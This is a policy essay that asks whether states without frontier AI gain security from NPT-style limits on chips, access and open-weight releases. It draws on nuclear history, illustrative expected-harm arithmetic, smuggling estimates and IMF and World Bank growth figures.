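# Do states without frontier AI gain security from limits on frontier developers?

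## The argument that limits protect the states left out

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), and every other member promises to do without nuclear weapons. Defenders of the treaty say that the members without nuclear weapons gain most from this unequal arrangement, because it keeps their neighbours from acquiring them too. Nearly all the developers of the most capable AI models are American or Chinese, and several proposals would make it harder for anyone else to join them. This raises a similar question about whether the other states gain security from such limits.

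### Frontier AI and four kinds of limit

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) defines it more narrowly as the models trained with the most computing power so far, which may also endanger national security. A frontier developer is a company or state project able to build such models. A holder state has frontier developers under its jurisdiction. In 2026, the holder states are mainly the United States and China. All other countries, including rich middle powers and small poor countries, are non-frontier states.

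Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that trains and runs AI models. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 10,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-2 did in 2019. Belfield thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download, run and alter.

A limit on entry stops new actors from building frontier AI. The main example is the American export controls on advanced chips, which began in October 2022, chiefly to hold back China. A limit on access decides who may use a model that already exists. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes "know-your-customer" checks, which would let a virologist with a verified need use abilities that a developer withholds from anonymous accounts. A limit on release bars developers from publishing a model's weights.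 *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skill of an expert virologist, since nobody can recall weights once they are public.

A cap on development, such as a moratorium under which the major powers would halt development once their models showed certain dangerous abilities, restrains the leading developers themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues reject such a moratorium, arguing that militaries want exactly those abilities and that no state could verify that its rivals had stopped. Unlike a cap, limits on entry, access and release resemble the NPT because they leave the leaders' abilities intact.

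### The nuclear argument

Ireland, a small state without nuclear weapons, made the case for an unequal rule in October 1958, when Frank Aiken, its minister for external affairs, spoke to a committee of the UN General Assembly. In *Press Release containing a Speech by Minister of External Affairs Frank Aiken*, Aiken (1958) said the existing nuclear powers were a few highly developed states with large cities, much to lose and little to gain in a nuclear war, and adversaries able to hit back. As the weapons became simpler and cheaper, he said, they would spread to states with less to lose. Some of those states were in regions where only a truce or a deadlock kept old enemies from fighting, and a bomb on one side would break the deadlock. Eventually revolutionary groups would have the weapons too. Aiken thought the danger would rise geometrically with the number of possessors, because one old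 Hiroshima-type bomb used in a local quarrel could set off a general war.

Ireland proposed that the nuclear powers would not supply the weapons to anyone else and that all other states would refrain from making or acquiring them. The State Department called the idea "potentially dangerous" and listed six reasons to oppose it, according to American telegrams in the National Security Archive's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*. In the first vote, on the single paragraph that recognised the danger of further spread, 37 states voted in favour, none voted against and 44 abstained, according to Boland (1959) in *The Prevention of the Wider Dissemination of Nuclear Weapons*, an Irish memorandum to the UN. Aiken withdrew the draft and submitted a new one each year.

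The Assembly adopted three of these "Irish resolutions": 1380 in 1959, 1576 in 1960 and 1665 in 1961 (O'Driscoll, 2024, *The Aiken factor*). The last, *Prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons* (UN General Assembly, 1961), called on governments to negotiate a treaty containing both halves of Aiken's proposal. According to the Irish diplomat Ronan (1961), in *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, it passed by acclamation, which sidestepped French objections.

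Articles I and II of the NPT contain those two halves. Under Article I the nuclear powers promise not to transfer nuclear weapons or help others to get them, and under Article II the other members promise not to make or acquire them. The negotiators added two terms. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology, and in Article VI the members undertake to pursue disarmament in good faith. Scholars disagree about how much these additions matter. Sokolski argues in *What Does the History of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Tell Us* that the original Irish logic required no added inducement, because limiting the spread of nuclear weapons benefits states with and without them. The political scientist Tannenwald, in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, regards the exchange as the principled basis that makes the treaty's inequality tolerable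 at all.

If Sokolski is right, the treaty pays for itself in security. That claim rests on five premises:

1. The threats a small state fears most come from its neighbours.
2. Each state will abstain if the others do.
3. Abstaining costs little, because civilian reactors stay available.
4. The existing holders are few and restrained.
5. Inspectors can detect cheating.

The best-known defender of the argument was Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who chaired the US government's group on nuclear non-proliferation from 1977 to 1979. He published "NPT: The Logic of Inequality" in the journal *Foreign Policy* in 1985. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987*, he said that several states belong to the treaty out of self-interest, because it keeps their neighbours from getting the bomb and puts inspectors on the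 spot to confirm this. He called a neighbour's arsenal a practical worry and the superpowers' arsenals a symbolic one.

Nye's cases support his claim that neighbours matter. When West Germany agreed to sell Brazil plants for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, Argentina pressed ahead with its own plutonium plant. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, Pakistan's prime minister vowed that his country would eat grass before it let India alone have the bomb. These cases show that arming spreads from rival to rival, but it is harder to say whether restraint does too. South Korea and Taiwan held back, but in Nye's account they did so because the United States made its protection conditional on their restraint, and a neighbour's promise mattered little.

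The premise that non-nuclear states lose little was stronger in 1968 than it is now. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make weapons-grade uranium, and Tannenwald describes growing pressure on non-nuclear states to give up such plants and buy their fuel abroad. The United Arab Emirates agreed to forgo them permanently. South Korea, a close American ally, resented being refused them when Japan was not. These terms take little from a state that only wants electricity, but a state that wants its own fuel industry loses a good deal.

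Nye argued in a Taipei Times column (2005) that states could accept unequal possession of nuclear weapons if the holders kept them for self-defence, took special steps to make their use less likely, used them to help preserve the independence of all states, and cut their arsenals as political conditions allowed. He judged that the NPT came close to meeting these conditions, but inspectors do not check whether the holders meet them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, must safeguard the facilities of the non-nuclear members, whereas the five recognised powers accept inspections voluntarily and at very few places. Tannenwald adds that no institution monitors disarmament in the way the IAEA monitors non-proliferation.

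Aiken conceded most on detection. He admitted that nobody could reliably detect, for example, the secret delivery of a bomb to an ally. He relied instead on motive, arguing that a power that gave weapons away would risk exposure and lose some of its own influence. The later record is mixed. Libya pursued a covert programme while it belonged to the treaty, and North Korea used its membership to disguise a weapons programme and then left.

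Defenders of the arrangement usually cite a forecast as evidence that it works. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy feared that many states would soon have nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (Nye 2023) puts his figure at up to twenty, though Nye has put it at 25 elsewhere. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. That is a real achievement, but the treaty doesn't explain the whole difference, since Nye also credits American protection of allies with slowing the spread.

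The inequality itself has always drawn complaint, even from France, which already had the bomb. In a note quoted by Dombey in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, France objected that the draft treaty confirmed "the supremacy of some countries" over the non-nuclear rest. In *Haves and Have-Nots* (2011), Christopher Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, answers bluntly that nuclear weapons put civilisation at stake, so an unfair distribution that averts catastrophe is a perfectly good outcome. His argument is persuasive about the world as a whole, but it does not establish whether a particular country is safer. Tannenwald gives a reason to expect the answer to differ between countries: some states own the weapons, others are protected by an ally's, and the rest have only norms and law to protect them.

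### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

In 1991 Ukraine inherited enough of the Soviet nuclear arsenal to hold the third largest in the world. Under the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, it agreed to return the weapons to Russia. In exchange, Russia, Britain and the United States gave it security assurances, which are promises by stronger states not to attack or coerce a weaker one, or to help it if others do. The three states promised to respect Ukraine's sovereignty and borders. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in February 2022. Many observers concluded that Ukraine had made a serious mistake by giving up the weapons.

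Nye answered them that July in the Diplomatic Courier's *Will the Ukraine War Fuel Nuclear Proliferation*. He wrote that the weapons were not ready to use. Ukraine would have had to remove the fissile material from long-range Soviet missiles, then reshape and repurpose it, which would have taken time and expertise, and Russia might have intervened sooner to prevent it. A state close to getting the bomb enters what Nye called a "valley of vulnerability", in which it alarms its enemies before it can deter them. He also rejected the wider lesson that a world of nuclear "porcupines" would be peaceful. Regions differ in how often governments fall, how firmly civilians control the military and how secure communications are, and each new arsenal adds to the risk of an accident.

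The reply is plausible for the 1990s. It is weaker for 2014 or 2022, because a Ukraine that had got through the valley would have been a different opponent, though nobody can now check what would have happened. It also leaves a problem for the neighbour argument, because Russia, the neighbour that attacked Ukraine, was one of the five recognised holders. The NPT kept Ukraine's other neighbours from having nuclear weapons, but this didn't help against Russia, which, as Nye says, also hinted at nuclear escalation to deter others from helping Ukraine. For a state that borders a holder, the neighbour it fears most may be the supposedly restrained holder itself.

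### Counting the gains and losses

A simple sum keeps these considerations apart:

net gain = N − H − F

N is how much a limit reduces expected harm from neighbours and criminals. H is how much it raises expected harm from the holders. F is the value of the benefits and defences that the state forgoes, including any deterrent it might have built. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Each term is the difference between a world with the limit and one without it, so H covers only the harm that the limit adds.

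The numbers in this nuclear example are invented. A small state has five neighbours, each with a 0.20 chance of acquiring nuclear weapons without a treaty and a 0.04 chance with one. A nuclear-armed neighbour coerces the state with a probability of 0.10, and the state loses 100 units if it is coerced.

Expected harm without the treaty: 5 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 100 = 10

Expected harm with the treaty: 5 × 0.04 × 0.10 × 100 = 2

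So N = 10 − 2 = 8. Let H be 1, because the holders act a little more boldly towards a state with no deterrent, and let F be 1, because the state gives up fuel plants and bears the burden of inspection. The small state's net gain is therefore 8 − 1 − 1 = 6, even though the treaty is unequal.

The result depends heavily on how much of the restraint the treaty itself causes. If alliances and expense already account for most of it, and the treaty only cuts each neighbour's chance from 0.20 to 0.16, then N falls to 2 and the net gain is zero. To represent Ukraine's position, suppose instead that one of the five neighbours is a holder, which the treaty does not disarm. With the original cut in each neighbour's chance, from 0.20 to 0.04, the other four contribute 4 × 0.16 × 0.10 × 100 = 6.4 to N. If F is still 1, the state loses from the treaty once H exceeds 5.4. An extra chance of about one in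 eighteen that the holder inflicts a loss of 100 would be enough, and a full-scale invasion would cause a far larger loss than a single act of coercion.

### The same argument for AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* is modelled on nuclear policy but makes a different promise to the states left out. Its non-proliferation measures target "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. The authors expect the great powers to deter one another. Terrorists are less predictable, so the authors would limit what they can do, and they hold that every nation has an interest in this.

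The measures fall into three groups. "Compute security" means treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any intended transfer. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and software inside each chip could estimate its location and shut it down in the wrong country. "Information security" means guarding model weights against well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees. The authors think keeping out the best state spies is implausible, and advise the superpowers against trying to be the only ones with capable AI. "AI security" covers safeguards on models the public can use, such as training them to refuse dangerous requests and checking customers' identities.

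A non-frontier state would benefit through the criminal part of N. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that attackers have a strong advantage in both bioterrorism and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, so a country with weak defences gains if fewer attackers have expert help. The neighbour part of N is much smaller than under the NPT, because even a hostile neighbour could go on buying chips under licence unless the exporting government decided that it was a pariah.

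The same authors also give reasons to take H and F seriously. They write that access to AI chips may come to define a nation's power, because AI agents can do the work of a skilled labour force. They also compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Their remedy is mutual sabotage, in which a state that seeks this monopoly should expect its rivals to disable the project. That may hold the superpowers in check. A country that cannot disable a foreign data centre would have to rely on one superpower to stop another, and it could not count on either to object when the other targeted a third country.

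Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is the proposal closest in form to the NPT. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set safeguards for frontier training and monitor compliance. Parties would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. This export rule borrows from Article III of the NPT, which ties nuclear exports to IAEA safeguards. Chips become outdated within months or a few years, so a state could not escape the rule by stockpiling them. The rule would cover less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and, by Belfield's estimate, fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Any state could qualify by adopting the safeguards, whereas the NPT fixes its list of nuclear-weapon states by date.

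Belfield gives several reasons why states would join. They would not want dangerous systems built carelessly in another country, because an accident or theft there could hurt them. They would not want a "compute haven", like a tax haven, to undercut their own rules. And once the agreement existed, they would want to keep their supply of chips, whether or not they agreed with it at first.

Only protection against careless development abroad is a gain in security of the kind Aiken had in mind. Governments that join to keep buying chips are avoiding a disadvantage that the agreement itself creates. A government could sensibly join for that reason alone and still be worse off than with no agreement, so wide membership would not show that members benefit. Belfield expects critics to call the agreement an unfair divide, as they do the NPT, and he names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia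 as large chip importers that might resent it. Few governments would have much say in the design, because the essential suppliers are in five places: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

The proposal is also in tension with its own premises. Belfield expects frontier training to need cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, more than almost any company and most states can afford. If so, cost already keeps most neighbours out, and a limit on entry would prevent little more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the five neighbours has a 0.05 chance of building frontier AI without the agreement and a 0.04 chance with it. N is then 5 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 100 = 0.5, and with H and F at 1 each the state ends up 1.5 units worse off. However, a neighbour could threaten others with a frontier model it did not build. It could rent one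 from a developer abroad or download open weights, and a rule about who may train frontier models would not by itself stop either.

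## How AI differs from nuclear weapons: dual use, civilian value and control of inputs

Unlike nuclear weapons, AI can be rented or downloaded, and critics of the nuclear comparison think the two technologies differ too much for the same rules to work. The defence researchers Horowitz and Kahn give three reasons in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025): AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, none of its inputs is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium, and it gains value gradually as it performs better, whereas a first bomb changes a state's standing at once. In *AI and the A-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), Klyman and Piliero also judged the differences more significant than the similarities, though they accepted that both technologies depend on scarce physical inputs.

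### What inspectors can tell apart

Making bomb material takes one of two industrial steps. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that splits most easily, slightly for reactor fuel and much further for a weapon. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from fuel that a reactor has already burned. A country that only wants electricity needs neither kind of plant, because it can buy finished fuel abroad and use it in an ordinary light-water reactor. The United States has nuclear agreements with nearly 50 countries, and Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear power without enrichment or reprocessing as the aim of those agreements.

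Inspectors therefore have something definite to look for. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) describes how the IAEA inspects power stations and research reactors in states without nuclear weapons to make sure that no material has moved to a military programme. Much of this work involves checking declared fuel against records. A hidden centrifuge hall is a violation whatever its owner says it is for. Chatham House called the agency's record extraordinarily successful, with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception. Israel and the United States were less confident, and in June 2025 they bombed Iran's enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow.

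Klyman and Piliero overstate the distinction between civilian and military nuclear technology when they say that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, since some countries recycle the plutonium into fuel for civilian reactors. Enrichment plants can also make either reactor fuel or weapons material. The distinction still exists, and most countries neither enrich uranium nor reprocess spent fuel.

An AI model has no separate stage of this kind. Klyman and Piliero point out that a system that helps scientists develop a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and that a service that writes bulk email for businesses could write disinformation just as easily. Software is perhaps the clearest example. A programmer who wants to repair a program needs a model that can find its security flaws, and an attacker wants to find the same flaws. The programmer and the attacker differ in what they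 do next, which may happen on another computer, out of an inspector's sight.

An inspector could still count chips, check that a developer followed agreed safeguards during training, or test a finished model for dangerous skills. These checks would give some protection against careless development abroad, but they would reveal much less about the owner's intentions than a clean report on a neighbour's reactor does. The safeguards also may not last, because fine-tuning (training a model further on new data) can remove them easily and cheaply, as Klyman and Piliero note.

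The assumption that inspectors can detect cheating is much weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons. A small state would not be much reassured to learn that a hostile neighbour had only civilian data centres, because the neighbour could use them for military work without moving or rebuilding anything.

States could try to separate permitted from restricted AI in two ways. They could distinguish between users instead of machines, as the customer checks proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues would do, or they could build a distinction into the technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes a study by Hickey of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which Washington and Moscow gave up a whole class of missiles. Hickey concluded that states should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart, so that inspectors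 could later enforce the distinction. This may be feasible for weapons that contain AI, but it is hard to see how it would work for a general-purpose model, which its owners value because it does so many things.

### Chips in place of uranium

A resource is excludable if whoever controls it can keep others from getting it. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works because nobody can make a bomb or run a reactor without materials that the cartel's members control. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips.

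The case for controlling AI through chips rests on how few companies can make them. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the chips that train AI models, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the advanced ones. TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Each machine costs at least $220 million, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), and chipmakers improve with production experience, so newcomers start behind and tend to stay behind.

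An ordinary middle power has little prospect of making its own AI chips if even China, with its money and engineers, is falling behind so quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* generously assumes that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's chips would provide computing power equal to only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's total in 2025 and 2 per cent in 2027. American and allied controls on chipmaking tools are a large part of the reason, because they have held SMIC, the manufacturer Huawei depends on, to an older production process.

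The first objection is smuggling. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimated its scale in two ways. One method added up the cases alleged by prosecutors and journalists, about 300,000 "H100-equivalents" (units of the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip), then corrected for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplied the number of black-market vendors in China by the volume each one handled. The combined estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's total AI computing power.

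The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators had detected between 10 and 80 per cent of all smuggling.

Most of the known cases are accusations that no court has tested yet. Fortune (2026) reports that in March 2026 American prosecutors announced the arrest of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, accused of running a $2.5 billion scheme. In a Florida case, they allege that two men set up a sham property company in Tampa and sent 400 Nvidia chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that were diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Several of these transit countries are non-frontier states, so a stricter limit would leave them with more of the policing and put them under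 more suspicion.

Epoch AI's central estimate is that such leakage amounts to about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If the same share of the world's bomb material went missing, the buyer could build a large arsenal, and the control would have failed completely. A buyer with 3 per cent of the world's chips has only 3 per cent of the computing power, so chip controls can leak badly and still slow a rival down. But they cannot keep the rival at zero, which is the result that makes the NPT worth having for a nervous neighbour.

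The second objection is substitution. Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to reproduce the technology eventually, because export controls give them an incentive to do so. The Council on Foreign Relations instead projects a widening gap, at least to 2027. Both could be right, since a gap can widen for some years before it closes. A small state deciding on a long-lasting agreement would care about the later years too.

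Better methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reportedly built an advanced model with less computing power and weaker chips than its competitors used. The effect on the frontier is uncertain, because a company with more chips can use the better methods too. But a country that wants a good model and doesn't need the best one can build it with fewer chips.

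The most serious weakness in the uranium comparison is that AI models can be copied. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on compute, concede two limits to the comparison: chips are harder to find than uranium because they give off no radiation, and nuclear technology has no counterpart to the release of a model's weights, after which the recipient no longer needs the chips that trained it. Running the model still takes chips, but far fewer than training it did, and a customer can rent them abroad. Epoch AI left rented computing out of its estimate because American rules generally allow Chinese customers to use chips in other countries.

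The NPT commits the nuclear powers not to pass their weapons on, whereas chip controls are the policy of one government and its allies, and that government can change that policy. In January 2026 the United States began to allow case-by-case sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. Countries that had counted on the controls to restrain China had no say in the decision. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. Those chips would provide more computing power than all the chips smuggled up to the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimate.

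On this evidence, chip controls can slow the building of frontier models but do little to limit who has capable ones. They mainly slow large, rich rivals of the United States. Few small states have such a rival as a neighbour, apart from those that border China.

### Degrees of possession

Everyone knows which states have nuclear weapons, and Horowitz and Kahn call the weapons' strategic value binary because even an old, crude bomb matters enormously. They group AI with aircraft carriers, machine guns, combustion engines and electricity. An early version of one of these technologies does not give a state the same standing, because their value depends on how well they work.

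A "non-possessor" of AI is hard to define because nearly every government already uses some AI, and anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model. A treaty would have to cap members' AI at some level of performance, or at an amount of computing power used as a proxy for it. As AI improves, ordinary products would soon exceed a fixed cap. If negotiators kept raising the cap to avoid this, members could acquire systems that were dangerous a few years earlier. The NPT's negotiators did not face this choice because even a bomb of 1945 design counts as a nuclear weapon.

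The premise that each state will abstain if the others do suffers accordingly. With nuclear weapons, two rivals who both abstain are both safer. With AI, much depends on the difference between them. In a simple model with invented numbers, let a neighbour's AI have level A, let the state's own defences have level D, and let the chance of a successful attack be

p = 0.10 + 0.005 × (A − D)

If both are at 80, p is 0.10. If a limit brings both down to 60, p is still 0.10, so the state gains nothing. If the limit brings only the neighbour down to 60, p falls to zero, and if it brings only the state down to 60, p doubles to 0.20. A limit that works like this protects a state only when it holds back the neighbour more than it holds back the state.

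The model leaves out attacks that the defender can't counter well at any level of AI capability. If expert help with a pathogen makes mass murder possible, and better AI does little to stop an outbreak, then lowering everyone's AI capability makes everyone safer, and the reasoning of the NPT applies again. Defenders and critics of AI non-proliferation disagree about how many threats are of this kind, and this is one of their main disagreements. In 2025, Horowitz and Kahn thought it was still uncertain whether AI's help with such weapons was a real or hypothetical danger. Hendrycks and colleagues based much of their strategy on the view that it is real.

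AI's gradual value also affects how much harm its holders can do. Once a nuclear power can destroy a small country, further warheads add little to the threat. Klyman and Piliero list among the features peculiar to AI that its advantages do not plateau. A limit that keeps out new entrants still lets the leaders extend their lead, so H, the harm a small state can expect from them, may rise every year after it signs, whereas it was fixed in the nuclear case.

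Superintelligence might bring back the threshold between a possessor and the rest of the world. Horowitz and Kahn accept that it could give its creator a lasting advantage over everyone else. But they call the concept ambiguous and unproven, and add that AI short of superintelligence still has strategic value, whereas a nuclear programme that hasn't produced a bomb mostly does not.

If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about the danger of a monopoly on superintelligence, non-frontier states have a strong interest in nobody developing it. Only a cap on development could achieve this, since a limit on entry would not restrict the companies closest to superintelligence. But crossing that threshold could be harder to recognize than the first nuclear test, because developers might not agree that a model had become superintelligent until some time after it had.

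### What a state gives up

Horowitz and Kahn put nuclear power at less than a tenth of the world's energy supply, and the NPT does not require its members to forgo it. It is harder to argue that states would lose little by abstaining from AI.

Estimates of what AI could add to other economies differ enormously, partly because they measure different things. Cerutti and colleagues give the most detailed set. They assume a ten-year gain in productivity for a benchmark country, b, and rescale it for each region, i:

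gain in i = (Pᵢ × Eᵢ) / (P_b × E_b) × Aᵢ × gain in b

P measures how prepared a place is, in its digital networks, skills and laws. E is its exposure, meaning the share of workers in jobs that AI can greatly affect. A is its access to AI technology, set at 1 where nothing restricts it. A model of the world economy then turns the productivity gains into gains in GDP. With full access everywhere, GDP after ten years is higher than it would have been without AI by these percentages:

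| Region | Optimistic case | Cautious case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4 to 5.6 | 1.8 to 1.9 |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| China | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Emerging markets in Asia, with Russia | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Low-income countries | 2.7 | 0.9 |

Cerutti and colleagues also ran the optimistic case with access to AI (A) set at 0.5 for low-income countries and every emerging market except China, to represent export restrictions and a shortage of advanced processors. GDP in those countries was about one percentage point lower than with full access, or roughly $1 billion a year by the tenth year for a country with a GDP of $100 billion. They assumed the halving and did not derive it from any actual rule, so the estimate is only as reliable as that assumption.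 The estimate may be too low for current systems, because the paper dates from April 2025 and models generative AI, while the World Bank now describes systems that carry out complex tasks on their own.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) is far more optimistic. According to its *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence*, AI could raise annual GDP growth in Asia and the Pacific by around two percentage points and add nearly $1 trillion to the economies of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations over a decade. Two extra points a year for ten years would leave GDP about a fifth higher, roughly seven times the IMF paper's optimistic figure for emerging Asia. In the full report, *The Next Great Divergence*, UNDP adds the condition "once scaled", so the extra growth would probably come later, when AI is in general use. A prudent finance ministry would plan on figures closer to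 the IMF paper's and treat UNDP's as a possibility.

UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development body, expects the AI market to be worth $4.8 trillion by 2033. This figure does not measure what poorer countries would gain from using AI, and much of the revenue would go to the holder states, since most of the leading sellers are American or Chinese.

None of these gains requires a country to build frontier AI, and for most countries the right to build it is worth very little. The World Bank estimates the hardware cost of a single supercomputer, owned by the American company xAI, at more than $7 billion. It projects that five American cloud companies will together invest more than $750 billion in 2026, which exceeds Argentina's GDP. Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues in *Import Imperatives* that middle powers will waste money and several years if they try to catch up, because even their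 most ambitious projects aim for the capacity America had a year earlier. He recommends that they import frontier AI under long-term agreements instead.

Using AI, by contrast, is cheap, because someone else has already paid for the training. The World Bank reports that the price of processing a million tokens (short pieces of text) with a model about as good as the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 in late 2022 to $0.07 in late 2024. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) puts the share of jobs that AI could make meaningfully more productive at 16.2 per cent in developing economies, not far below the 18.7 per cent in rich ones.

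For AI, the term F, the value of what a state forgoes, therefore has two parts: a small loss from not building it and a potentially much larger loss from not using it. The kind of limit determines which loss a state bears.

A limit meant only to stop more countries from building frontier AI can also restrict their use of it, because the same chips train models and run them. A nuclear supplier can sell a country reactor fuel and refuse to sell it centrifuges, but a seller who withholds advanced chips to prevent training also makes it harder for the country to run models at home. The country then has to rent computing from foreign cloud companies and risks losing that supply.

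A limit on releasing open models deprives a state of models it can download and alter. The World Bank considers these models perhaps the most important reason AI is affordable for poorer countries, because local developers can adapt them to local languages and diseases, and competition from them holds down the prices of closed models. Even without a treaty, commercial decisions are already reducing this access. Open models fell from 56 per cent of notable new releases in 2020 to about 40 per cent in 2025.

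A country can lose all the benefits of frontier AI if a limit on access shuts it out altogether, but it loses almost nothing if the limit only requires a virologist to prove their identity.

Some states would also lose more than others from limits on frontier models. Much of the AI that helps poor countries now is modest technology. *The Next Great Divergence* cites a credit-scoring system in Mongolia that has supported more than $70 million in small loans, and flood forecasts in north-east India that have become twice as accurate. The World Bank notes that predictive systems of this general kind can run on a laptop with local data, and that poor electricity, schooling and internet connections may hold many countries back more than geopolitics does. Countries in this position would lose little today from a limit on frontier models.

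The IMF paper's formula also implies that middle-income countries can lose more from restricted access than poor ones. If the benchmark gain is 4 per cent, a middle-income country with 0.9 of the benchmark's preparedness and 0.8 of its exposure gains 0.72 × 4 = 2.9 per cent, and loses about 1.4 points of that if its access is halved. A poor country at 0.5 and 0.6 gains 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 per cent and loses 0.6 points. In the IMF simulations, emerging markets likewise lost more from restricted access than low-income countries did. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, also finds that better-prepared economies are likely to gain more in the short term.

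Leicht argues that middle powers need AI close to the best available, for three reasons. He expects firms with weaker systems to lose business to foreign rivals, officials to face large numbers of AI-written filings and legal challenges, and attackers to have nearly the best models regardless of the rules. The first reason is the least certain, since it assumes that small differences between models will decide competition across whole industries, as they do today in high-speed share trading. The World Bank is generally relaxed about using older models, but it shares the third worry and singles out fraud detection and cyberdefence as fields where falling behind is dangerous.

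A poor state with few computers loses little by abstaining, at least for now, but a country like South Korea or Brazil loses a lot. The NPT did not divide states this way, because nearly every member could have nuclear electricity as well as its neighbours' restraint.

### Uses of an imperfect comparison

Defenders of the comparison mostly accept these differences. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, found that the arguments in the works she reviewed seldom depended on the two technologies being alike. Some writers borrowed concepts, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they adapted nuclear deterrence to AI. Others looked to nuclear history for mistakes to avoid. A third group pointed out that governments in the 1940s seriously discussed handing atomic energy to an international body, and argued that equally bold ideas about AI deserve consideration. On this view, finding that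 a nuclear policy would fail for AI is a useful result.

That is a fair defence of the comparison as a research tool. It gives much less support to the claim that limits protect states without frontier AI. Unlike the research use, that claim requires AI to resemble nuclear weapons, because a state's neighbours must remain without the dangerous technology and others must be able to confirm that they do.

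Two of the works in Hatz's review come closer to meeting that need. Baker, who studied how states verified nuclear arms control, argues that checking an AI agreement could become about as manageable as past nuclear cases if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments developed the methods early. For large training runs, this answers the objection that software is invisible, but it does not cover a model that someone has copied.

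Boudreaux and colleagues note that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American offer to place atomic energy under international control, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In their account, the NPT succeeded only after the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop further spread. They doubt that a similar bargain on AI is likely until the major powers share some idea of what stability would mean. Their account concerns what the powerful states wanted, but Ireland's campaign shows that small states also wanted a rule against further spread, for their own reasons.

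The critics propose other forms of regulation. Horowitz and Kahn prefer bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Klyman and Piliero would restrain conduct where they cannot restrain possession. They cite the American–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which left both navies intact but regulated how close their ships could come to each other. RAND, an American research organisation, also compared AI with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and pointed out that governments must treat physical and non-physical assets differently. Rules on conduct suit a small state in that they don't require it to give up any technology, but they depend on the good behaviour of neighbours it distrusts.

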